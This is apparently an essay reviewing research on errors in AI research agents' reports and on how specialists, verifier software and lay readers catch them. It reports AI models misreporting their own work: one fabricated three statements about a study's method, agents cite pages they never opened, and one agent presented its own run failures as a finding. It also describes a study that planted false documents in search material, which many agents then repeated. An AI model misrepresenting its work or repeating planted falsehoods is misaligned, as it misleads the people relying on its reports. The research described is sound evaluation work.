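The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong page. But an agent with two calls can say little beyond what one or two pages contain, so it may be making easier claims.

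The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. The paper doesn't give sample sizes for each depth, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 49 claims for Claude at 50 calls and 120 for GPT-5.4 at 150. One or two long reports could contain 120 claims, so a couple of bad reports might explain GPT-5.4's sudden drop at the end.

Length has a smaller effect in the studies that isolate it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths without web search. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They concluded that the model mentions what it knows best first and then has to use facts it knows less well. An agent with web search can look for more facts, so this cause may matter less for research reports. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment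 between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that models answered the same factual questions less accurately in one long answer than separately, and did worst on the facts requested last.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) found that internal contradictions also accumulate in AI-written fiction, roughly in proportion to its length. If factual errors in reports did the same, one error per 20 sentences would mean about 15 in a 20-page report and 225 in a 300-page one. Both reports would be equally accurate per page, but readers of the longer one would have far more errors to find.

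### Conclusions that are firmer than their sources

Comparing a claim with one page can't show whether a conclusion fairly represents ten. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured smoothing, or how far conclusions overstate what the cited sources allow. Suppose a report concludes that "heat pumps cut heating bills in cold countries" and cites four studies. Their system would handle it in five steps:

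1. An AI model picks out the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, and keeps any qualifications the report attached to them.
2. Two agents go through all the pages the report cites. A supporting agent collects evidence for the conclusion, and a sceptical agent collects anything that contradicts or limits it.
3. The system lists the topics that bear on the conclusion, such as insulation and the price of electricity.
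4. It files each piece of evidence under a topic, so that findings for and against the same point are side by side.
5. An AI judge scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 according to the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, and 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means something important has to change, such as how widely the conclusion applies. A 4 means it needs recasting, and a 5 means it needs replacing. If three of the four studies covered only well-insulated houses and the fourth found higher bills in draughty ones, the conclusion about heat pumps would probably score 3, because it should be limited to well-insulated houses.

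The team tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. In the table, "materially smoothed" means a score of 3 or more and "severely smoothed" means 4 or more. Each range runs from a system's lowest result on the four sets to its highest.

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed | Cited pages it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
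| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0.2–2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1.1–3.5% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Not visible |

Even the most careful systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. Few conclusions were entirely wrong. Scores of 5 never exceeded 2% for the commercial systems, so the usual overstated conclusion was a defensible claim made too strongly.

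To test the AI judge, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them almost as often, matching that researcher's score 56% of the time and coming within one point 93% of the time. However, that researcher agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings that a conclusion was materially smoothed. The researcher also saw a smaller gap between the systems, with average scores of 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with the judge's 1.71 and 3.04. People would probably put Gemini's rate of materially smoothed conclusions below 85%, but they would still rank it behind Luna.

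### How smoothing happens

Singha Roy and colleagues found three recurring errors. Agents combine separate findings into a result that nobody has tested. One report said that three techniques together would let AI models grow without slowing down, but its sources showed only that each could save computation in some settings. Agents also leave out the conditions under which a result was found, as in the heat pump example. Finally, they present questions as settled when the sources leave them open. One report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem in training AI on data held by different institutions, when the method only reduces it.

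Smoothing was stronger when the question asked for a winner or a broad overview. Requests for foresight often ask for both, as in "Which energy technologies will dominate by 2040?" Asking under what conditions each technology would do well might make the agent less likely to drop the qualifications.

Combining sources seems to be much harder for agents than summarising one. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, summaries of a single page had mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, depending on the system. AI-Q's summaries of all the pages a search returned had mistakes in 62% of sentences.

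Agents also often cite pages they haven't opened. On one set of questions, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page that it had opened. It worked mostly from search snippets, typically of about 585 characters, which may leave out limitations discussed further down the page. Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full on the same questions, but Anthropic encrypts the page content in its search results, so the researchers couldn't see how much text it had received without opening anything. Opening more pages doesn't prevent smoothing by itself. QUEST opened the largest share and still smoothed heavily, perhaps because a second model reads each page and passes on only extracts relevant to what QUEST was looking for.

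The researchers then tried to reduce smoothing by giving two agents the full text of the pages they had cited, instructions to be careful, or both. The instructions were to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements between sources, use conclusive language only where the sources justified it, and avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion. The table gives the share of conclusions still materially smoothed.

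| What the agent had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Anyone commissioning a report can copy the instructions into the request, but the instructions work much better if the agent also reads its sources. The score doesn't account for uncited studies, so a report that missed all the unfavourable ones could get a perfect score.

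### Why a newcomer is likely to miss it

In an unfamiliar field, smoothing is probably the confident error readers are most likely to accept. Reading the cited passage may not expose it, because the study exists and the passage agrees with the report. To notice the problem with the heat pump claim, the reader would have to find the paragraph about draughty houses in the fourth study, with no reason to suspect it was there. An energy specialist might already know that insulation matters and wonder why the report didn't mention it.

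Agents also tend to leave out the kind of evidence that would correct a conclusion. Zhan and colleagues grouped the passages that agents had retrieved by similar content, then compared small and large groups that were about equally relevant to the question. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. A finding that only one source reports is therefore less likely to reach the reader than one that many sources repeat. Agents also relied more on what they found early in their research than on what they found later, even when the later material was more relevant.

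### How one wrong figure spreads

Some errors spread beyond the chapter where they start. Suppose an AI agent writes a report on elderly care in Westmark, an imaginary country with 150,000 care workers in 2025. According to the official source, the workforce shrank by 12,000 over four years, or 3,000 a year. The agent misreads this as 12,000 a year.

It then makes a simple forecast,

$$W_{2035} = W_{2025} - 10L,$$

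where $W$ is the number of care workers in a given year and $L$ is the annual loss. An error of 9,000 workers in chapter 1 becomes an error of 90,000 in the forecast.

| Part of the report | With the wrong figure | With the right figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, present fact | "Westmark loses 12,000 care workers a year." | It loses 3,000 a year |
| Chapter 4, forecast | "Only 30,000 care workers will be left by 2035." | 120,000 will be left |
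| Chapter 7, scenario | "It is 2035, and robots run the night shift in every care home." | Most homes are short of staff, but people still run them |
| Chapter 9, recommendation | "Spend €3 billion on care robots by 2030." | Better pay and training might be enough |

Only the sentence in chapter 1 has a footnote. The number 12,000 doesn't appear in chapters 4, 7 or 9, so an editor who corrects it and searches for other uses will leave the recommendation unchanged. Readers may become more confident as they read, because four chapters seem to agree about the shortage, though all four depend on one misread sentence. A claim register can prevent this if it has a column listing the claims that rely on each entry.

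Real agents produce similar chains. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes one that began when a search tool summarised several web pages about a new US Space Force office and added a claim found in none of them, that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases. A research agent copied the claim into its notes and attached links, and the lead agent put it in the final report with citations to three real articles. In another chain, a research agent invented a detailed procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands that don't exist. The lead agent reduced it to a vague sentence about scheduling, which made the invention much harder to recognise.

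It is less clear how common such chains are. Zhan's team found that at most 1.8% of the steps agents planned were built on earlier hallucinations. For Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the research. Zhao and colleagues altered facts in the opening sentence of biographies, such as a date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before, at 91.2% against 90.8%.

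This is more reassuring for biographies than for foresight. A wrong date of birth has little effect on the list of films an actor made, but a forecast calculated from a wrong figure will be wrong even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

The original error may also come from a source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote false but believable documents for 100 research tasks and added them to the material that agents could find. With one such document present, an average of 54.7% of the final reports adopted its false conclusion; none did without it. The document's position in the search results hardly changed this rate, and adding more false documents raised it only slightly.

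The agents should have been able to catch this, because five AI models with web search, including the three that ran most of the agents, had each judged every document misleading when asked to check it before the experiment. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar failure to check a convenient answer against the underlying records. Agents that had solved a task correctly could switch to a false answer after researchers added one plausible document that stated it directly. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, telling the agents to verify what they found, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

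### Does the report's confidence help?

Readers who check only the hesitant passages can miss errors, because models are sometimes confident when they are wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents three times each and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In the harder version, where irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98, but only 81% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an average of 93.5 for its answers in this range and 89% of them right.

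Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. That share is uncertain because the grading program rejected some correct answers for being worded differently. A provisional rescoring lowered it to about 50%. *DualStake* (2026) also found that research agents are usually overconfident unless developers train them to match their confidence to their accuracy. Such training reduced overconfidence without making the answers less accurate, but the models were small.

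These tests use questions with known answers, but most questions in a foresight report have none. For debate questions, *DeepTRACE* (2025) instead calls an answer overconfident if it gives only one side and expresses the strongest level of confidence. This would catch a report that argued only for care robots, and did so with the strongest confidence, but it would miss one that mentioned both sides and then firmly backed one on weak evidence.

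Tone isn't much help in spotting errors either. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with Fable 5, the model gave accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. When Sánchez challenged it, the model admitted making up the statements. This is a single case, but it shows why checking a few numbers isn't enough to trust the explanation around them.

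*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) proposes attaching a confidence estimate to each claim rather than to the whole report. How useful that would be depends on the model. In the harder version of Sánchez's test, Fable 5 gave six answers a confidence below 60, and five of them were wrong, so a reader could have found five errors by checking just those six answers. Sol gave no answer a confidence below 60.

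## Whether specialists and software find the errors

When a checker finds nothing wrong with a report, either the report is accurate or the checker has missed something. One way to help tell which is to alter a few sentences in the report so that they are certainly false, then count how many the checker catches. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists this way in *DeepFact*, and the specialists did much worse than one would expect from the case for specialist review.

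### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

The team, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions on topics where they had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper. Research agents from OpenAI and Google, plus an open-source agent, wrote reports answering these questions. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each agent. That made 15 reports, so there were presumably only five specialists.

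The specialists had to check 621 claims, and the team knew in advance whether 143 of them were true. Of those 143, 23 were true and made narrow statements that their citations supported. The other 120 were planted errors, modelled on mistakes that research agents make. One swapped two studies' authors, crediting each with the other's finding. Another changed the share of soil bacteria carrying a resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300. In a third, a study of Duolingo language learners had found that grit was among the factors linked to better listening scores, but the altered sentence called grit the "primary factor" and said that motivation and age had little influence.

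The specialists knew that the claims included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Without a verifier, they judged 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. Marking every claim "unsupported" would have been correct 84% of the time, because 120 of the 143 claims were false.

A score of 60.8% means 87 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Between 33 and 56 of the wrong answers were planted errors that the specialists accepted, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they wrongly rejected. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, and they had rated their confidence as high. About a month after the study, the team showed them the known-answer claims and explained how it had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so they could recognise the errors once somebody pointed them out.

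Huang and colleagues deliberately chose PhD students over faculty members, who often paid less attention to fine detail in a pilot study. The pilot also showed how narrow expertise can be. Someone who trained language models by trial and error was slower and less accurate when checking a report about language models that look things up in documents. A second checker from a slightly different field tended to defer to the first, which increased agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Two specialists per field are therefore much less useful than they seem if only one knows the exact topic.

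A better objection is that the study tested specialists on the wrong task. The argument for specialists is mainly that they notice a missing study, or know that wheat needs more water in the Gulf than elsewhere. Huang and colleagues asked them to judge single sentences, and much of that work is looking things up. The result is good evidence against having specialists check sentences unaided, but it is not much evidence about how well they spot omissions.

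### Judging a verifier's evidence

The specialists then went through three more rounds. In each, a software verifier checked the same claims and gave reasons for its verdicts. Where a verdict differed from the current answer, the specialist compared the evidence and kept the better-supported answer. The team warned the specialists that the software could be wrong.

Each round used a stronger verifier. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent. The second was the team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5. The specialists' score rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. By the end, they could have missed at most 13 of the 120 planted errors.

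The next table shows who corrected or misled whom in the first of these rounds.

| What happened | Share of known-answer claims |
|---|---|
| Both were right from the start | 44.8% |
| The specialist was wrong and accepted the verifier's correction | 22.4% |
| The specialist was right and resisted a wrong verdict | 13.3% |
| Both were wrong, and the answer stayed wrong | 11.2% |
| The specialist was wrong and rejected a correct verdict | 5.6% |
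| The specialist was right, but the verifier misled them | 2.8% |

SmolAgents was right about 73% of the time, so the specialists and the software did better together than either did alone. The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they should have accepted, and rejected 19 of the 23 wrong verdicts that could have misled them.

The two also tended to fail on different claims. The specialists were wrong on 56 claims and SmolAgents on 39. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about

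$$\frac{56 \times 39}{143} \approx 15$$

claims. The actual number was 16. A second checker adds most when its mistakes have nothing to do with the first one's, and here they were close to that. None of those 16 claims improved, probably because the specialists reconsidered a claim only when the software disagreed with them.

Some of the improvement over the three rounds may have come just from rechecking the claims, since the study had no comparison group that rechecked them without a verifier. Because most of the known-answer claims were false, a specialist who only became more suspicious would also have scored higher. But suspicion can't explain the whole rise, because rejecting every claim would score only 84%.

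### How DeepFact-Eval works

DeepFact-Eval looks for evidence beyond the sources that a report cites. It checks a claim in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries meant to bring up different relevant documents.
3. It searches Google, and a cheaper model summarises each document.
4. It writes follow-up questions about details that matter to the claim but are missing from the summary, and looks for the answers in the document.
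5. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches once more. Then it gives a verdict and its reasons.

The fourth step is the main difference from older verifiers. A report might claim that diesel use in Port Ellery's harbour has fallen by 60%. A search snippet might read "diesel use down 60%", while a paragraph further down limits the figure to ferries, excluding cargo ships. A verifier that reads only the snippet would approve the claim.

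The table compares DeepFact-Eval with the general research agent GPT-Researcher and four older verifiers that work mostly from search snippets. All ran on GPT-4.1 except in the last row. A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or is inconclusive.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims it approved | Approved claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
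| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 67.7% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have been at least as accurate as any of the four older verifiers. Those four mostly erred by rejecting supported claims. By a rough calculation from these figures, SAFE approved only about a fifth of the unsupported claims, much like DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, but it also rejected 59% of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher instead approved about three quarters of the unsupported claims, so it would be close to useless for finding errors despite its 69% accuracy.

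The scoring rule put the older verifiers at a disadvantage because they split each sentence into small facts, and the study counted the whole sentence as unsupported if any of them failed. If a program approves each true fact 85% of the time, a true sentence with five facts passes only $0.85^5$, or 44%, of the time. Someone auditing a report would have the same problem, though, because they need to know whether the whole sentence is safe to use.

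Changing the model made less difference than changing the method. With GPT-4.1, accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on how the program looked for evidence. With DeepFact-Eval's method, accuracy ranged from 72.5% for a small open model to 87.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. For anyone choosing a verifier, how it searches is still a better first question than which model it uses. Checking related claims in groups of ten is much cheaper, but it cut accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

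The test somewhat favored DeepFact-Eval. For claims without a known answer, it treated the specialists' final verdicts as correct, and the specialists had read DeepFact-Eval's arguments before reaching those verdicts. If the arguments persuaded them of something false, the test would count DeepFact-Eval's mistake as correct. The comparison also used only 15 reports. Huang and colleagues put DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher at between 7 and 23 percentage points, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

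Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the test claims were unsupported. For example, one report said that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred an injection for preventing HIV to daily pills. The trial was not due to finish until December 2025, and the press release that the report cited mentioned neither the trial nor the figure. The share for whole reports is probably lower, because the team picked important claims and ones that software had already marked as doubtful.

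### Shared blind spots and shared sources

The software that checks a report may be very similar to the software that wrote it. If both run on the same model, a false claim that the writing agent makes because of its training may also get past the verifier. Planted errors are a poor test of this, because someone creates them by changing what the agent wrote. A verifier could catch nearly all of them and still miss the agent's own errors.

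In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had verifiers judge each other's evidence, with no specialist involved. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the verifier under review was alone. This was true even when SmolAgents and DeepFact-Eval ran on the same model, so two programs can share a model without missing all the same things. But the software judging the evidence could use only what one of the two had already found, so a second opinion from software didn't help when neither had found the decisive document.

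Verifiers built on different models can also make the same mistake because they search the same internet. DeepFact-Eval, for example, approved a report's claim that researchers had trained a special model to score long texts, because it found a later paper that said they had. The specialist opened the original work and saw that the researchers had used existing language models as judges and trained nothing. A verifier from another company could easily have stopped at the same later paper. Telling the software to find the original source and show the passage is probably a better safeguard than adding more verifiers.

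Software also checks some subjects better than others. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), language models checked news stories written by themselves or by other models. They assessed national and international stories better than local ones, and unchanging facts better than changing ones. A foresight report on a small port or a new technology is full of local and changing facts, so verifiers may do worse on it than on the academic questions in DeepFact.

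Giving the software good evidence seems to help. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They were unreliable without curated evidence, even when they could reason at length and search the web. A claim register could supply some of that evidence, but if the writing agent chose its passages, the verifier may receive only those that favour the report.

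### Partly right and partly supported

A yes-or-no verdict is too crude for many claims in a foresight report. For example, "Norland's data centres will use 40 terawatt-hours by 2035" has a source and the right number, but it presents one scenario as a forecast. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can make such distinctions. The team, from the policy research institute RAND, asked the systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which allowed for partial inaccuracies, inferences, unsupported assertions and conflicting opinions.

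The systems were right between 48% and 54% of the time, which is well above chance but still low. This isn't comparable with DeepFact-Eval's 83.4%, because these systems had to choose among six answers rather than two, which is harder. RAND would also count it as a mistake if a system called a partly inaccurate claim unsupported, though either label would send a careful reader back to the source.

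Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend trying newer reasoning models, so the systems they tested were probably not the strongest available. They also suggest adding claims that draw on several reports. Such claims would be more like the conclusions in a foresight report, and probably harder to judge.

The team had hoped that AI would write most of the test claims, but the systems struggled to produce complex ones, so people had to substantially correct and refine the claims. Planting realistic errors in a report will probably require some work by hand.

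### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge that scores a whole report can't check its score against a single passage, so its preferences affect the result more than a verifier's would. If a judge preferred AI-written text, for example, it would score an AI-written report too high, especially on qualities such as depth that can't be checked against a source.

A judge also has to know what good work looks like. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. So a model's benchmark scores are a weak guide to how well it does an analyst's job, and probably to how well it would judge an analyst's work.

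*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the previous round met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average. A fact-checker could have missed one of the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs never reached an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the 22% against the logs would have confirmed the figure. To see the mistake, somebody had to know how such experiments work and ask why so many runs had failed.

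Judges can also be better at ranking agents than at scoring a single report. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares an automated test of scientific research agents with people's preferences, and treats accuracy about a system as a separate question from accuracy about one answer. Averaging explains why the two can differ. Suppose a judge's score for a report is typically off by 10 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, its average over $n$ reports is typically off by

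$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points, which is only one point for 100 reports. Such a judge could reliably tell a company which of two agents to buy, but someone with one report on rare earths would still face the full 10 points. Averaging wouldn't remove a steady preference for AI-written text either.

An AI judge's agreement with people may also have little to do with whether it catches factual errors. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes a set of long documents that people scored for logical structure, presentation and bias. A judge could match all those scores without noticing a wrong number. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) concludes that AI judges that score general qualities ignore crucial dimensions, and treats reliable evaluation of long reports as an unsolved problem.

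On the other hand, people's verdicts are an imperfect standard, so a comparison with them can make software look worse than it is. Suppose a verifier is right about 90% of claims and the human labels are right about 80%, with unrelated mistakes. On yes-or-no questions they will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the time. That is almost exactly how often DeepResearchEval's checking agent agreed with human experts, though nobody knows whether this is the reason.

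Huang and colleagues found some support for this when they ran DeepFact-Eval on ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers that experts had labelled. The software disagreed with the labels on 90 of 200 claims. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and sided with the software on 28. But the team rechecked only disagreements, so it would have missed any claims that the software and the label both got wrong, and rechecking could only improve the software's score.

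### Dividing the work

The evidence favours having software research every claim and specialists judge what it finds. If 27 of 100 claims like those in DeepFact were unsupported, a verifier that performed as DeepFact-Eval does with GPT-5 would flag about 22 of the 27 and about six of the 73 supported claims. The specialist would then judge about 28 claims instead of 100, and each of the 28 would come with a written argument and links to evidence.

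The software would approve about five unsupported claims, so they would never reach the specialist. The specialist should therefore also check the key claims that the software approved. In DeepFact, the specialists gave their own verdicts before seeing the software's. It makes sense to keep that order for key claims, because someone who sees "supported" before reading a claim may not check it carefully.

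Specialists should also look for problems such as omitted studies and conclusions that don't follow from correct numbers, because software that checks one claim at a time doesn't look for them. DeepFact doesn't show how good specialists are at finding these problems.

No study found so far tests this division of labour on foresight reports of several hundred pages. Huang and colleagues told their specialists to avoid questions about the future, such as predicting trends, and treated forward-looking statements as impossible to verify. Their specialists judged about 40 claims per report, but a 300-page report might contain thousands.

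An organisation could measure its own checkers in the meantime. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long report, and the checkers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. They have caught 75% of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of the real ones, the report originally contained about

$$\frac{30}{15/20} = 40$$

real errors, and about 10 are still in it. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, as a changed date is easier to spot than a missing study. The editor also needs a list of the planted errors, so that all 20 come out again before anyone uses the report.

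## Whether a reader new to the subject can tell

Even the specialists in DeepFact missed many planted errors when they worked without software. A reader new to the subject has to find errors with less knowledge and often nobody to ask.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people handle false answers from AI systems. They separate three things that studies often confuse. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong. Verification means checking it against another source, though people can check and still miss the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

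Suppose three people who each want to start a seaweed farm read in an AI-written report that kelp sells for $900 a tonne. The first never doubts the price. The second opens the cited page but misses a note that the price is for dried kelp, a tonne of which takes several tonnes of fresh kelp to make. The third doubts the price but has no time to check it. All three put the wrong number in their business plans, though a warning could have helped only the first. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism, so researchers often have to guess why an aid worked or failed.

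### Warnings

The easiest help to give readers is a general warning, such as Caswell's one line saying that the 2025 journalism report contains errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, researchers lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but specific false claims from an AI still influenced them about as much.

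A third experiment tested a permanent disclaimer and two other aids on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems. Each aid made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some conditions. But the aids generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will also reject true claims.

Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study, descriptions of an AI system's typical failures helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A foresight report could include a similar note, such as "This agent often drops the conditions under which a result was found." But the evidence for such notes is still limited, and no study in the review compared error-prone topics with safer ones.

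### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for judging links and explanations. In it, 308 American adults received eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most participants were close to newcomers. An AI called Theta gave a prepared answer to each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

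| What came with Theta's answer | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. A foresight report consists largely of explanation, so it may persuade readers even where it is wrong.

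It doesn't follow that readers would be better off with bare answers and links. If an AI is right a share $q$ of the time, and people are right with probability $a$ when it is right and $b$ when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is

$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

Given the figures in the table, people judge claims more accurately with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, they would judge about 69% of claims correctly with sources alone, 74% with both, and 90% by accepting every claim. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the calculation suggests that when a claim sounds odd, newcomers should open the source rather than reject the claim for that reason alone.

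Opening a source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked on at least one link, and 24.2% of the time if they had links but didn't click. Most answers were still wrong after a click, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, in which case clicking helped less than the gap suggests.

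Visible contradictions helped participants somewhat in spotting wrong answers. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which contradicted the answer because they make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three explanations had contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions.

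### How often people open the sources

People rarely open the sources behind an AI answer in ordinary searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-generated summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The count includes only clicks on the first three sources, and only if the source was the next page visited. Many searches are also about things that hardly need checking.

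People click on sources more when someone asks them to judge an answer, but still not much. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12%. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, the click rate was 25.8%, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. In an earlier study by the same team, where 16 people thought aloud, the click rate was 63.8%.

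Singha Roy and colleagues found that research agents often don't open the pages they cite. A reader who skips the links may therefore be trusting a page that neither the reader nor the agent has read in full.

Putting the evidence beside the claim seems to help a great deal. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict and two documents that opened in the same window. 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three people opened none. But some of the extra reading may have come from the task, which, unlike the others, asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

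Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved these decisions. It does show that explanations can replace reading the documents, since 83% of participants without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

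Experience may help too. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from Asta, which writes cited summaries of scientific literature. Users were 27% more likely to click on the evidence behind a statement on their fourth query than on their first. These users chose to return to a research tool, so they were probably keener than most readers.

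### Whether knowing the subject helps

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated how much they already knew about the claims, and these ratings didn't affect the results. However, the team had replaced claims that people in a pilot study found too familiar, and all participants had the relevant documents in front of them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much real expertise helps.

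Two small studies in *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) suggest what that advantage might be. The researchers watched people use an AI system that answers questions from a database of facts about food, chemicals and disease. In the first study, two food science students and three computer science students mostly read the answer first and then looked for evidence that matched it. One computer science student accepted answers that "looked generic enough". But one food science student also skipped checking when an answer matched expectations, so knowledge can make people careless.

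In the second study, one of six food researchers doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The researcher opened the source and found that the curcumin had been injected into the berries as an experimental treatment. Anyone could have understood this from the source, but the researcher had the advantage of knowing which of many claims to doubt.

A medical experiment shows that newcomers can be very bad at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually internet search. When the models were given the full descriptions on their own, they named a relevant condition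 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did.

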